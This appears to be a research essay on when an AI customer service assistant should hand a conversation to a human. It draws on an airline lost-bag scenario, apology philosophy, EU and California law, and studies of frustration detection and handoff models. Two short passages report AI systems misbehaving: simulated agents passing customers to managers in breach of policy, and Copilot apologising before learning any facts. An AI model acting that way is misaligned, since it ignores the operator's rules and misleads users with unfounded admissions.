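If this is right, people should value replies that seem to take effort, effort should count for more when it comes from a human, and human replies should seem more effortful. The data fit the first two predictions. Participants gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort. In the second study, each additional point of perceived effort was associated with a 1.00-point increase in perceived empathy for human replies but only a 0.59-point increase for AI replies. The third study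 found a smaller difference in the same direction. The difference in the fourth study was about as large as in the second, but with far fewer ratings it was not statistically significant.

The third prediction failed in all four studies. Participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, judging how much work such a reply would have taken a human writer. In that case, the effort scores partly measure how careful the text looked. The link between effort and empathy is also less convincing than it seems, because the same person rated both just after reading the reply, and someone who likes a message may rate it higher on everything.

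The data support part of the proposal but leave its central claim about relationships largely untested, because the human writers were strangers and the participants knew it. A stranger's reply, however long it took to write, is weak evidence that the recipient matters to anyone. People may choose humans simply because they are generally reluctant to rely on machines, which Wenger and colleagues also consider possible. The best evidence that more than this reluctance is involved comes from the group who waited just to have a person read their story.

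### Offering the choice

AI replies were rated higher in Wenger and colleagues' studies, but participants rated only the replies they had chosen. Nobody who had asked for a human got a machine instead, as happens to customers whose company offers only a bot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) addresses this gap directly, and its finding is in its title. If that holds for customer service, a company cannot use the high ratings of AI replies to justify withholding a person from someone who wants one.

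The evidence also does not support the opposite rule of handing off everyone who is upset. The humans in these experiments were students, online volunteers and crisis responders, with time to write. Call center employees are strangers too, but they may have a queue of callers and no training in grief. (A later section covers how they treat upset customers.) Distress alone does not show that a call center employee would comfort our passenger better than a well-written reply. Automatic handoff would also transfer people who would rather have stayed with the machine, and at two in the morning there might be nobody to take over. In *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, Ong points out that the AI answers at that hour and does not get tired.

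Unless life may be in danger, the assistant should often answer well and then ask whether the person wants to talk to a human. It could acknowledge what the letters meant, explain the claim briefly, and say that an employee is available if the passenger would prefer one. The offer should include the likely wait and what the employee can do. Otherwise, the passenger may choose an employee expecting them to raise the limit, which they may not be able to do.

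People's choice between AI and a person does not reveal a fixed preference, even when the offer is fair. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* also reports that AI support shifted people's preferences when they had not chosen it, so a company that always puts the bot first may be changing what its customers ask for. People also turn to AI because they have no human to turn to, and the passenger who declines to wait forty minutes for a person is responding to the queue as well as to the machine. Some people will be too upset to want another decision. The assistant has to guess for them, and the experiments only slightly favor a person.

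## Apology, authority and the legal right to reach a person

Two of the passengers with lost bags want more than comfort. The one writing for the third time wants the airline to admit what it did, and the one asking for a warehouse search wants a decision. Both might ask for "someone accountable," which can mean several things.

Someone accountable can accept blame, for example by admitting on an airline's behalf that it sent a passenger's bag to the wrong city and then ignored the passenger. They may also have the power to grant an exception, such as searching for the bag after the file has closed. They may have to give the passenger reasons for a refusal, and reverse it if the reasons are bad. And they may bear the consequences of a mistake, as when an airline loses a lawsuit or an employee loses a job.

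An airline usually has different people explain a decision, change it and accept blame for it. A baggage manager can approve a search without being to blame, while a chat desk employee can apologize but has no power to spend money. An AI assistant can explain a refusal as well as most employees can, although arguing with it is of little use if it cannot change the answer. The airline could also let it approve searches up to some cost. It is less clear whether an assistant can accept blame.

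### The case against machine apologies

A speaker needs *standing* to accept blame, apologize or make a commitment on a matter. A stranger in the baggage hall can be sorry that the letters are gone but cannot apologize for losing them.

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that chatbots cannot genuinely apologize. It begins with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a *categorical apology*, the weightiest and most formal kind, which has twelve typical features. Here is what each would involve for the lost bag.

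| Feature of a categorical apology | In the case of the lost bag |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the facts | The bag went to the wrong city, and nobody made the promised call |
| Accepts responsibility | The airline takes the blame |
| Comes from someone with standing | The speaker is not a third party to the wrong |
| Acknowledges each harm | It covers the ignored messages as well as the bag |
| Identifies the moral principle | A company should keep its promises to customers |
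| Shares that principle | The airline agrees that breaking the promise was wrong |
| Recognizes the victim as a moral agent | The passenger is owed an account of what happened |
| Expresses unconditional regret | There is no "if this caused any inconvenience" |
| Reaches the victim | The passenger receives it |
| Commits to reform and redress | The airline fixes the cause and makes up for the loss |
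| Has the right intentions | The speaker is not just reading out a script |
| Has the right emotions | The speaker feels sorrow, guilt or sympathy |

The recording that apologizes for the delay while you wait to speak to your bank is at the other extreme. Magnus and colleagues call this a *rote apology*. It acknowledges the delay and reaches the right person, but it has few of the other features on the list and does no more for the caller than music would.

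A language model can write a sentence to match nearly every row of the table. Magnus and colleagues argue that the words are not enough, because the model has no sorrow or intention behind them. But Smith treats his list as an ideal for measuring apologies. A poor score therefore shows only that a chatbot's apology carries little weight, and Magnus and colleagues need further arguments to show that it isn't genuine.

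An apology is a *performative* utterance, which means it does something instead of describing something. A player is out when the umpire says so, but not when a spectator shouts the same word. Apologizing also requires first-person attitudes, since "I was wrong" is a thought about oneself. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of first-person sentences, and Magnus and colleagues argue that echoing those sentences does not give it first-person beliefs.

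Perhaps people can treat the output as an apology without believing that it is one. The philosopher Fintan Mallory defends a similar view about factual statements. He argues that we pretend a chatbot is telling us something, and that the pretense is useful because we learn about the world from it. Magnus and colleagues reply that pretending a chatbot is sorry teaches us nothing beyond the pretense. They allow that people could learn something from a system's apologies if it apologized more profusely for graver mistakes and declined to apologize when it had made none.

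Their other argument is moral. Apologies repair relationships, and a victim who accepts one treats the offender as capable of change. Many chatbots start each conversation afresh. Even if a chatbot does better next time, the improvement does not come from a change of heart expressed in the apology. Chatbots also apologize to almost anyone who complains. In one example, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by claiming that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry" before the user had said what the question was.

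Some of this will become outdated. Assistants increasingly remember earlier conversations, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have something like beliefs. But a better memory would not give a chatbot standing.

Magnus and colleagues mostly discuss chatbots that apologize for their own mistakes, so the argument also needs adjusting for the airline's assistant, which did not misroute the bag. The assistant is a bystander to the loss, like the stranger in the baggage hall, if it speaks only for itself. If it speaks for the airline, the question is whether the airline can apologize through it.

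### Letters, scripts and junior employees

Companies often apologize by letter, and people accept some of these letters as apologies even though a company, like a chatbot, feels no sorrow. The letter needs no beliefs or moral agency because it only carries a message from the organization that did the wrong and can change how it acts. By the same reasoning, an airline might be able to apologize through an AI assistant even if Magnus and colleagues are right that the assistant itself cannot apologize.

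A serious letter of apology usually comes from someone who read the file, concluded that the airline was at fault and had the authority to put that in writing. If an assistant writes "we are sorry we sent your bag to the wrong city" ten seconds after the complaint arrives, there may be no such person, and the airline's staff may never learn of the apology. A general instruction to apologize to unhappy customers does not solve this, just as a bank's approval of a recorded message does not stop the message from being rote.

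The airline could enable the assistant to deliver a real apology. An employee could confirm the fault and approve the wording. Or the airline could decide in advance that whenever the baggage record shows a misrouted bag, the assistant will admit the error, open a search and report the failure to the team responsible for fixing it. No employee would have looked at the particular case, but the admission would rest on evidence and lead to action. That arguably does more for standing and reform than sympathy from an employee who can promise nothing. It would not satisfy a passenger who wants a human being to feel bad about the letters.

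A junior employee has less of an advantage over the assistant than one might expect. She did not lose the bag herself, she cannot commit the airline to change, and she may be reading from a script. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella et al., 2025) counts a scripted "Sorry for the delay" as a rote apology even when a human operator delivers it. But the employee can mean her apology. She belongs to the organization that lost the bag, and she can argue the customer's case to her manager. She can also make a small promise of her own, such as calling back on Friday, and keep it.

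The assistant should therefore hand off a grievance to someone who can investigate and speak for the airline, or to a junior employee who can reach that person quickly. Until then, it can use the record to tell the passenger where the bag went and acknowledge that nobody called, without pretending to feel remorse. It should not promise that the airline will do better unless the airline has decided to change something.

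### What people want from a chatbot's apology

The hotel robot experiments showed that customers respond to apologies from machines. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz worked with Ashktorab and others to find out which kinds of apology people prefer. The 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot gave a woman called Alice a bad answer. In one, it suggested nursing or teaching after she said she liked problem solving and working in teams. In the others, it cited an article that did not exist or gave the wrong time for a reservation.

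Participants then chose between two apologies, each followed by the same correction. The rote version was only "I'm sorry." The explanatory version added the cause of the error, and the empathic version described how the error might have affected people.

| Chatbot's mistake | Order of preference | Statistically significant preferences |
|---|---|---|
| All three mistakes (1,326 choices) | Explanatory, empathic, rote | Explanatory over both others; empathic over rote |
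| Wrong reservation time (438) | Explanatory, empathic, rote | Explanatory over both others; empathic over rote |
| Gender-biased career advice (446) | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over both others |
| Invented article (442) | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Ashktorab and colleagues required a p-value below about 0.017 because they made several comparisons. The preference for explanatory over rote apologies for the invented article (p = 0.040) did not meet that threshold.

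About half of the participants who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. Of those who rejected one, 12 percent complained of excuses or shifted blame. That complaint helps explain the result for the career advice, where the chatbot attributed its assumption to biases in its training data and some participants thought it was justifying itself. The airline faces a similar risk. The passenger will probably welcome an explanation of how the bag ended up in the wrong city, but "we are receiving a high volume of messages" doesn't adequately explain why the airline ignored the passenger twice.

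The experiment did not compare a chatbot's apology with a person's, or with a correction alone, so it cannot show how much the apologies helped. The chatbot also fixed each mistake immediately, and Alice thanked it, but nobody can fix the letters immediately.

Participants also rated how much chatbots control and are responsible for their own actions, giving an average of 2.5 out of 7. When explaining their ratings, 31 percent pointed to the humans who build or use the system. People who think this way will presumably want to hear from the company when it has wronged them.

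### Who is liable for what an assistant says

The law is fairly clear about who bears the consequences. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, arose after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, even if they had already traveled. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow applications after the trip.

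Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

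The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts, but it undermines one argument for handoffs, that a customer must reach a human for the company to be liable. It also supports treating the assistant's words as the company's own, which would be necessary for a company to apologize through an assistant. But Moffatt won because the answer was wrong. An airline whose assistant correctly tells a grieving passenger the compensation limit has made no such mistake, and the passenger has no similar claim.

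### Rights to human help in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that affect someone legally or in a similarly serious way, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. If the company relies on a contract or the person's consent to justify the automation, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The EU's data protection authorities, in their guidelines on the article, require the human reviewer to have the authority to change the decision.

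This is close to what the passenger asking for an exception needs, but few customer service chats would qualify. An assistant that explains the treaty limit has not decided anything about the passenger. If it refused the search, that would be a decision, though perhaps not one serious enough to qualify.

The right to human assistance in Directive (EU) 2023/2673 covers only financial services sold at a distance, such as a loan taken out online. Wilson described it much more broadly in July 2026, telling Irish radio audiences in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* that "shoppers" would soon have this right. Arthur Cox (2026), an Irish law firm, notes that the directive replaced the older rules from June 19, 2026. Ireland's finance minister signed the national regulations on June 30, according to William Fry's *EU Distance Marketing Directive Transposed into Irish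 Law*.

When a seller uses online tools, including chatbots, the directive (Council of the EU, 2023) gives the consumer the right to "request and to obtain human intervention" before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The preamble says that help before signing should be free and available during business hours, and it gives renewals and major difficulties as examples of justified cases. The purpose is to make sure people understand what they are buying. The human has to explain the contract but does not need the power to alter it.

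For most other purchases, EU law is weaker. The legal blog Inside Privacy says consumers have no general right to demand human contact when dealing with a company's chatbot. In a 2019 case about Amazon, the EU's Court of Justice held that an online seller does not always have to provide a telephone number. Unless' *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?* explains that chat or a call-back can be enough if customers can make contact quickly and communicate efficiently. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, but Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

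### California and New York City

California went further with AB 1609, which its governor signed on September 28, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide and customers whose account address is in California. It excludes free services, including free versions of services that also have a paid tier.

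A covered business may not present a chatbot as human. During its regular business hours, the business must give customers a simple way to ask for a human agent. Once a customer asks, it must make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. After that, it must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and the total wait, including any queue for escalation, to an hour. The time limits for the first response do not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

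AB 1609 exempts hospitals' communications about health care, credit reporting agencies, lines reserved for other businesses, and telephone and water services that comply with certain state rules. It also excuses failures due to emergencies, outages and other events beyond a company's control. It does not exempt airlines, but the federal Airline Deregulation Act bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, and an airline could argue that the federal act overrides AB 1609.

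Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. That is very little for a company of this size unless each customer counts as a separate violation. A company also satisfies the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance.

New York City's consumer protection department proposed its own rule in October 2026. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that businesses would have to disclose automated customer service and let people talk to a person instead. They would also have to avoid repeatedly sending people to menus that do not answer their questions, or giving them irrelevant or incorrect information. Failing to disclose the automation at the start would be a deceptive trade practice, according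 to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

### The argument over AB 1609

AB 1609 was originally stricter. The version that the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced in January required a live representative within five minutes. In a public comment that March, Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the time limits too rigid. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), objected that the bill covered even free services and barred companies from putting callers on hold for five minutes. The Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) opposed applying the bill to services that businesses sell to one another.

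Lawmakers addressed many of these complaints by allowing 15 minutes or an appointment, leaving out free services and exempting business lines. These changes did not resolve the basic objection, which CalChamber repeated in June, that large companies would have to pay for more human support, service might get worse and prices might rise.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) argues that customers already bear a burden when they spend hours on a problem that a person could solve in five minutes. It stresses that the bill applies only to very large companies and does not prohibit chatbots. The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur argues that automated systems often struggle in situations that call for judgment, flexibility or empathy, which is partly an argument for need-based handoff. A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union with an interest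 in the outcome, sponsored the bill.

The committee's evidence of public demand is not very strong. It cites a study in which 70 percent of Americans found automated phone systems frustrating, but many of those systems are far cruder than current assistants. It also cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent would rather wait a minute or more for a live person than use an AI assistant immediately, but only about 23 percent would wait longer than five minutes. A company can comply with AB 1609 by connecting a customer after 15 minutes, but most of the people surveyed would rather use the assistant than wait that long.

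One version of the cost objection should also worry supporters of human service. AB 1609 entitles every customer who asks to the same prompt response, so someone who wants a delivery date read aloud waits in the same queue as someone in distress. If companies do not hire more staff, the customers who most need a person could wait longer. Nobody can yet measure how often this will happen, because the law is not in force.

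### People who do not ask

The adopted laws share a limitation that matters more here than the length of the wait.

| Law | Whom it protects | What starts the right to a human | Must that human be able to change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People facing serious, fully automated decisions | The person's request | Yes, according to regulators' guidelines |
| Directive (EU) 2023/2673 | Consumers buying financial services through online tools | The person's request, plus a justified reason after signing | No |
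| California's AB 1609 | Customers of large businesses | The person's request | No |

An assistant can't rely on people to ask for a human when they need one. The grieving passenger may be too upset to think of asking, or may assume that a company with a chatbot has no staff to talk to. The passenger who would benefit from an exception may not know that the airline can pay more than the treaty requires. The assistant's correct answer makes things worse for that passenger, because saying that compensation is capped at about 2,780 Canadian dollars suggests that there is nothing more to ask for.

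AB 1609 does little to prompt customers to ask for a human agent. The June version that the Judiciary Committee analyzed required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" way to ask for one. The enacted text requires only a simple way, and a company can comply by responding to commonly understood commands. An assistant that connects anyone who types "agent" might therefore satisfy the law without mentioning that agents exist. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, also required companies to estimate the wait and let customers choose between the next available agent and an appointment. The final law does not require an estimate, although people need one to decide whether to wait.

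Those who do ask may still reach the wrong person. AB 1609 defines an agent as any employee, contractor or representative who provides customer service or support, so the company can comply by connecting the passenger to someone who repeats the compensation limit.

New York's proposal comes closer to covering people who stay silent. According to *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026), it would require businesses to connect customers to a human quickly if the chatbot cannot fulfill their request. But this makes the handoff depend on what the chatbot can do. An assistant that explains how to claim for a lost bag appears, judging by the words alone, to have fulfilled the request, even if the passenger needed something else. The ban on irrelevant answers might help a passenger who keeps getting the same paragraph, though a company could reply that the paragraph was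 accurate and on topic.

Legislators have a good reason to rely on people asking for a human. An inspector can check whether a company provides a way to reach an agent and how long customers wait, but would find it much harder to prove that software should have noticed someone's grief. Laws on chatbots and suicide risk are an exception, because they require some systems to respond to what a person reveals. Elsewhere, an assistant can comply with every rule on reaching a human and still fail to hand over people who need one but don't ask. Its developers have to decide what counts as a sign of need and when the assistant should mention that a person is available.

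## The signals that a person is needed

When a person hasn't asked for a human, an assistant has to infer the need from what they request, how often they have written, how they word their messages, what they reveal about their circumstances and whether they reply. All of this evidence is ambiguous, because people who need only the answer often behave in the same ways.

### What the person asks for

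The clearest signal is a request for a person. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) examines an automated system that books appointments and routes enquiries. Its real users often asked for a human, while people in conversations staged for research almost never did. A request doesn't show why someone wants a human, and some people ask out of habit before the assistant has had a chance to help.

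A request for an exception suggests that the person needs someone with the authority to grant it. An assistant can usually recognize such a request by comparing it with the policy, without judging anyone's mood. It may mistake a plea for a request for an exception when the rules already grant the favor. For example, a passenger who begs for a baggage fee refund that the policy allows needs only a form. The assistant may also lose people who accept a refusal too quickly. Deng and colleagues simulated a customer who said "never mind" as soon as the agent refused. In 34 of their cases, the policy required the agent to notify a manager after refusing. Agents completed 71.6 percent of those conversations with a neutral customer but only 47.7 percent with the customer who gave up, who had usually left before the agent could take a callback number.

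Questions about blame or reasons are harder to interpret. The answer to "Which city did my bag go to?" is in the baggage record. "Why did you ignore me?" probably has no answer there and may be a demand for someone to admit fault. Another simulated customer in Deng and colleagues' study always wanted the reason behind an outcome. Even when the agents had approved the request, they passed this customer to a manager in 31.2 percent of conversations, compared with 3.8 percent for the neutral customer. Most of these handoffs broke the policy, though some may still have been justified.

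Customers who asked about side effects (21.1 percent) or wanted more options (14.1 percent) also reached a manager unusually often, even though they had no grievance. The models may have been reacting to any conversation that continued after the task was done.

### History, wording and circumstances

A repeated message suggests that the last answer did not settle the matter, even if the person is polite. About 8 percent of user messages in the booking system closely repeated an earlier one, compared with 2 percent in the staged conversations. But someone who says "no" to four appointment times in a row is only negotiating, and every detection method that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tried had trouble with exchanges like this.

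Repeated contact on different days is stronger evidence that a passenger needs a person, but the assistant can see it only if the company links the passenger's chats to one case file.

Angry or sad wording is the signal that developers have worked on most. The booking system studied by Hernandez Caralt and colleagues originally searched for insults, profanity and words for negative emotions. The researchers had experts label 555 conversations and found that every conversation the search flagged involved a frustrated user, but that it caught only 1 percent of such conversations. A standard sentiment model, given whole conversations, caught 92 percent of them but also flagged 89 percent of the others, partly because it reacted to the system's own apologies.

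GPT-4o did much better when given a description of frustration and the full conversation. It caught 96 percent of the conversations with frustrated users, and about three-quarters of its flags were correct. Language models still did poorly on conversations of up to three turns, which gave them little information.

Very short messages are difficult even for current models. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) examined 714 patient turns from 30 follow-up calls made by an automated clinical agent. Listeners heard frustration in 39 one-word turns. Five language models, working from transcripts, each caught only three or four of these. Patients in two of the calls gave the same answer, "Some of the time," and listeners heard frustration in only one.

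Audio helped some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 when instructed to attend to how the patient spoke, but only four otherwise. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse overall with audio than with transcripts. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) reports that seven of eight voice models detected strong acted anger, but none reported mild frustration in a synthetic voice unless the words matched it. A typed chat has no tone of voice, so a passenger's reply of "Fine" is hard to interpret.

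Signs of vulnerability include a recent death, an illness, debt or confusion about what is happening. They suggest that a mistake could do unusual harm, or that the person may struggle to argue their own case. But people often mention such things because the request requires it. Jake Moffatt could hardly have asked Air Canada about bereavement fares without mentioning a death. An assistant that transferred everyone who mentioned one would make many of them wait for a simple answer about fares.

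### When the person stops replying

Someone may fall silent after a correct answer because they have what they came for, or because they have given up. Companies struggle to tell which, even when people staff the chat. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examines customers who typed a question while waiting in a queue and wrote nothing after an employee replied. Some had read the reply and left, and others had left before it arrived.

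These ambiguous cases made up 3 to 70 percent of conversations at 17 companies, and 22 percent on average. At one American telecommunications company, a classifier that used the text of the conversations identified 51.8 percent of these cases as customers who had left without being served. As far as the researchers know, companies count all such customers as served. The 51.8 percent figure does not apply to a chatbot that answers at once, because it has no queue to abandon, but a company using one can make the same mistake by treating every silent customer as satisfied.

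Other services draw the opposite conclusion from silence. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), which analyzes conversations from the counseling service Crisis Text Line, treats a conversation as unsuccessful if the person in crisis drops out. *TRACE* (2026), a method for finding dissatisfied users in the logs of AI agents, groups an abandoned session with a thumbs-down. Treating silence as either success or failure would be wrong for some of the lost-bag passengers. The airline would learn more by sending a short message the next day to ask whether the claim went through.

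### Predicting a handoff turn by turn

Researchers were training software to combine several of these signals before large language models were widely used in customer service. *Time to Transfer* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) defined the task as *machine-human chatting handoff*, in which a model must predict after each message whether a human should take over.

The data came from 7,500 chatbot conversations about clothing and makeup on Taobao. Experts labeled every message "normal" or "transferable." They chose "transferable" if the customer asked for a human, got an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion, and sometimes if either side repeated itself. Only about 19 percent of messages received this label, but 93 percent of the conversations contained at least one, so a company that acted on every label would have transferred nearly all its customers. The labels are also only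 the experts' judgments. No human took over in these conversations, so nobody could see whether a handoff would have helped.

The model first estimates how difficult each message is, using the words, their order and their parts of speech. It gives more weight to rare words and has separate settings for customers and the chatbot. It also scores positive or negative emotion, then combines all of this into a list of numbers, or vector, v<sub>t</sub> for message t.

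The model then compares the message with everything said before it by taking the dot product of v<sub>t</sub> with each earlier vector, v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>t−1</sub>. These products help it detect when someone is repeating themselves. Finally, a recurrent network, which carries information from one message to the next, turns the results into a probability that the conversation should go to a human.

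In one conversation, a customer kept asking how to get a "buy two, get one free" offer. The chatbot eventually replied with a long list of promotions, and the model flagged that reply. The customer did not ask "Is any human here?" until five messages later.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the model to see how much each contributed. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of transferable messages the model caught and the share of its flags that were right.

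| Version of the model | F1, clothing | F1, makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing model | 61.8 | 62.1 |
| Full model | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| Without the emotion score | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| Without the difficulty features | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| Without comparison to earlier messages | 63.7 | 63.8 |

Removing the emotion score reduced performance the least. Emotion may matter more than this suggests, because the score came from a simple sentiment tool and the model could also learn about emotion from the words themselves. The emotion score also looks more useful on a metric that gives partial credit for flagging a nearby message.

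### Adding satisfaction

A year later, *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff and Service Satisfaction* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2021) presented one model that predicts both handoffs and the customer's final rating. The data were 13,540 rated Taobao conversations. The model estimates how satisfied the customer is at each message, although customers rated only the whole conversation. It uses the estimates for the customer's messages, but not the chatbot's, to help predict handoffs.

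Satisfaction helps because it depends on more than the customer's tone. In one example, a customer with dull skin asked which product to buy, and the chatbot suggested ordering something and returning it if it did not suit them. An earlier satisfaction model recognized the customer's negative messages but still predicted an acceptable rating. The joint model linked those messages to the useless advice that caused them and correctly predicted that the customer would be unsatisfied.

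The joint model also uses the timing of the need for a handoff to predict the rating. Conversations in which the need arose late tended to get lower ratings, so the model gives late problems more weight.

For handoffs, the joint model's F1 was 69.2 on clothing and 65.9 on makeup, compared with 66.7 and 61.1 for the 2020 model on the same data. When the researchers stopped the two tasks from exchanging information, the scores fell to 65.6 and 62.0, so the exchange seems to account for most of the gain.

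### Keeping track across turns

Newer systems use a language model to interpret messages but do not always let it decide whether to hand the conversation to a human. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that serves customers of a financial platform. For each message, a language model identifies the topic and may signal that a human seems necessary. Ordinary program code then updates a record of the conversation, including how many clarifying questions the assistant has asked and how many times the customer has requested a human. Fixed rules applied to that record determine whether the handoff goes ahead.

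Typing "ridiculous" once is not enough to send our passenger to an employee. Mazza and Levi make a similar distinction in their compliance checker, which judges whether a handoff was warranted from the whole conversation, but whether one happened from only the agent's last reply.

One risk of counting is that the record resets when the topic changes, so that old information doesn't affect a new problem. If the software treats the lost bag and the missed phone call as different topics, the angriest passenger's count returns to zero. A rule that waits for a second request would also frustrate someone who has clearly asked for a person once, and might break California's new law. Clear requests and signs of danger should therefore bypass the count, which should apply only to weaker signals such as irritation.

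Wu and colleagues do not report which thresholds they use or how accurate the handoffs are. The design is sensible, but it is not yet clear how well it works.

### Why sentiment is a poor substitute for need

An assistant that judges by tone can transfer the wrong passenger. Someone who calmly asks for the search to be reopened may still need an employee with the power to do it, while someone who curses the airline in every message may want only a refund, which the assistant could pay at once.

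Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated customers. Agents scored an average of 88 out of 100 on meeting the needs of a customer who became frustrated after a refusal and mainly wanted a reason and other options. They scored only 37 with a quieter customer, who mildly doubted a fact and wanted the agent to check it. Neither customer necessarily needed a human.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026), which looks for dissatisfaction in real ChatGPT conversations, suggests that a change from the user's earlier behavior or style may be informative. A chatty passenger who suddenly writes one-word replies might deserve more attention than one who was blunt from the start. But software and people often disagree about feelings. In NatWest's test of an assistant for distressed customers, *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), their ratings of qualities such as empathy and frustration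 agreed only about 60 percent of the time. Anger may also come too late to be a useful signal, since Wang and colleagues found that handoffs at Alibaba did little to restore service quality once customers were upset.

### The four passengers again

Suppose all four passengers mention that the suitcase held letters from their late father, and none asks for a human.

| Signal | Wants the procedure | Is grieving | Is writing for the third time | Wants an exception |
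|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a person | No | No | No | No |
| Repeated contact | No | No | Yes, if the chats are linked | Perhaps |
| Anger or grief in the wording | No | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Question about blame or reasons | No | No | Yes | No |
| Request for an exception | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sign of vulnerability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possible meaning of silence | Has what they need | Feels too upset to continue | Has given up on the airline | Thinks the limit is final |

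The father's death appears in every conversation, so the assistant cannot use it to decide whom to transfer. The request for an exception and the repeated contact are much more useful, and the assistant can identify both without guessing how anyone feels.

The grieving passenger is the hardest to identify. Only the wording distinguishes them from the passenger on a lunch break, and a grieving person who writes briefly would look the same. Even if the assistant recognizes the grief, it does not know whether this passenger would prefer to talk to a person.

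### Asking directly

The assistant can ask, "Do you want me to sort this out, or would you rather speak to someone?" The passenger knows whether the letters were background or the whole point of the message. By asking, the assistant also lets people know that a human is available.

An unnecessary question wastes time. Wu and colleagues' reviewers counted a clarifying question as an error if the company's help articles already contained a precise answer, and the program limits how many such questions the assistant can ask. Wu and colleagues also trained a model on 117 pairs of better and worse decisions. The better decision was to ask a question instead of giving an unsuitable answer in 53 pairs, and to answer instead of asking in 26. Most of this work concerned missing facts about a customer's problem, so it is only a rough guide to asking whether someone wants a human.

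Offering to bring in a person also creates demand for one. Many of the needless handoffs in Deng and colleagues' test began when the agent could not explain a problem and offered a manager. Real customers may decline more often than simulated ones, but some will accept just because they were offered a person, and other customers will wait longer as a result.

The assistant can reduce these problems by answering before it asks. The passenger on a lunch break can ignore a question at the end of the reply, and the one who gives up easily will see it before leaving. The wording should also fit the case. Offering to "sort this out" promises too much to the passenger who wants the warehouse searched, because the assistant cannot order a search. The assistant would be more honest to say that it can file the claim now but only a baggage manager can reopen the search.

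Asking the passenger who is writing for the third time whether they would like the assistant to try again may do more harm than good. They have to explain once more that it has not helped, which the airline's records already show.

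## The rule for choosing between answering and handing off

Once an assistant has roughly estimated how likely a passenger is to need a person, it must decide whether that likelihood justifies an employee's time. The standard rule weighs the expected harm from a mistake against the employee time a handoff would take. This works well when the answer is doubtful, but an assistant following the rule would never hand off a passenger when it is certain of the answer, so the rule needs another term.

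### Two costs and a threshold

In the notation of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, a handoff costs c<sub>l</sub>, the labor of the person who takes over, and a wrong answer costs c<sub>w</sub>, which is larger. An answer that is right with probability p therefore costs (1 − p)c<sub>w</sub> on average, and the assistant should hand off when this exceeds c<sub>l</sub>, which means when

p < 1 − c<sub>l</sub>/c<sub>w</sub>.

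Suppose a wrong answer about the baggage claim costs the airline ten times as much as a handoff, so that c<sub>w</sub> = 10 and c<sub>l</sub> = 1. The threshold is then 0.9. At p = 0.85, answering costs 1.5 on average, so a handoff is cheaper. At p = 0.95, answering costs 0.5 on average, which is less than a handoff.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that, if the assistant estimates p accurately, 1 − c<sub>l</sub>/c<sub>w</sub> is the only threshold that minimizes the average cost. With a lower threshold, the assistant uses some answers that cost more than a handoff would, and with a higher one, it hands off some cases that would have cost less to answer. The threshold is unique only if some cases fall close to it. If every answer in the airline's chat had p = 0.98, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 would produce the same decisions at the same cost.

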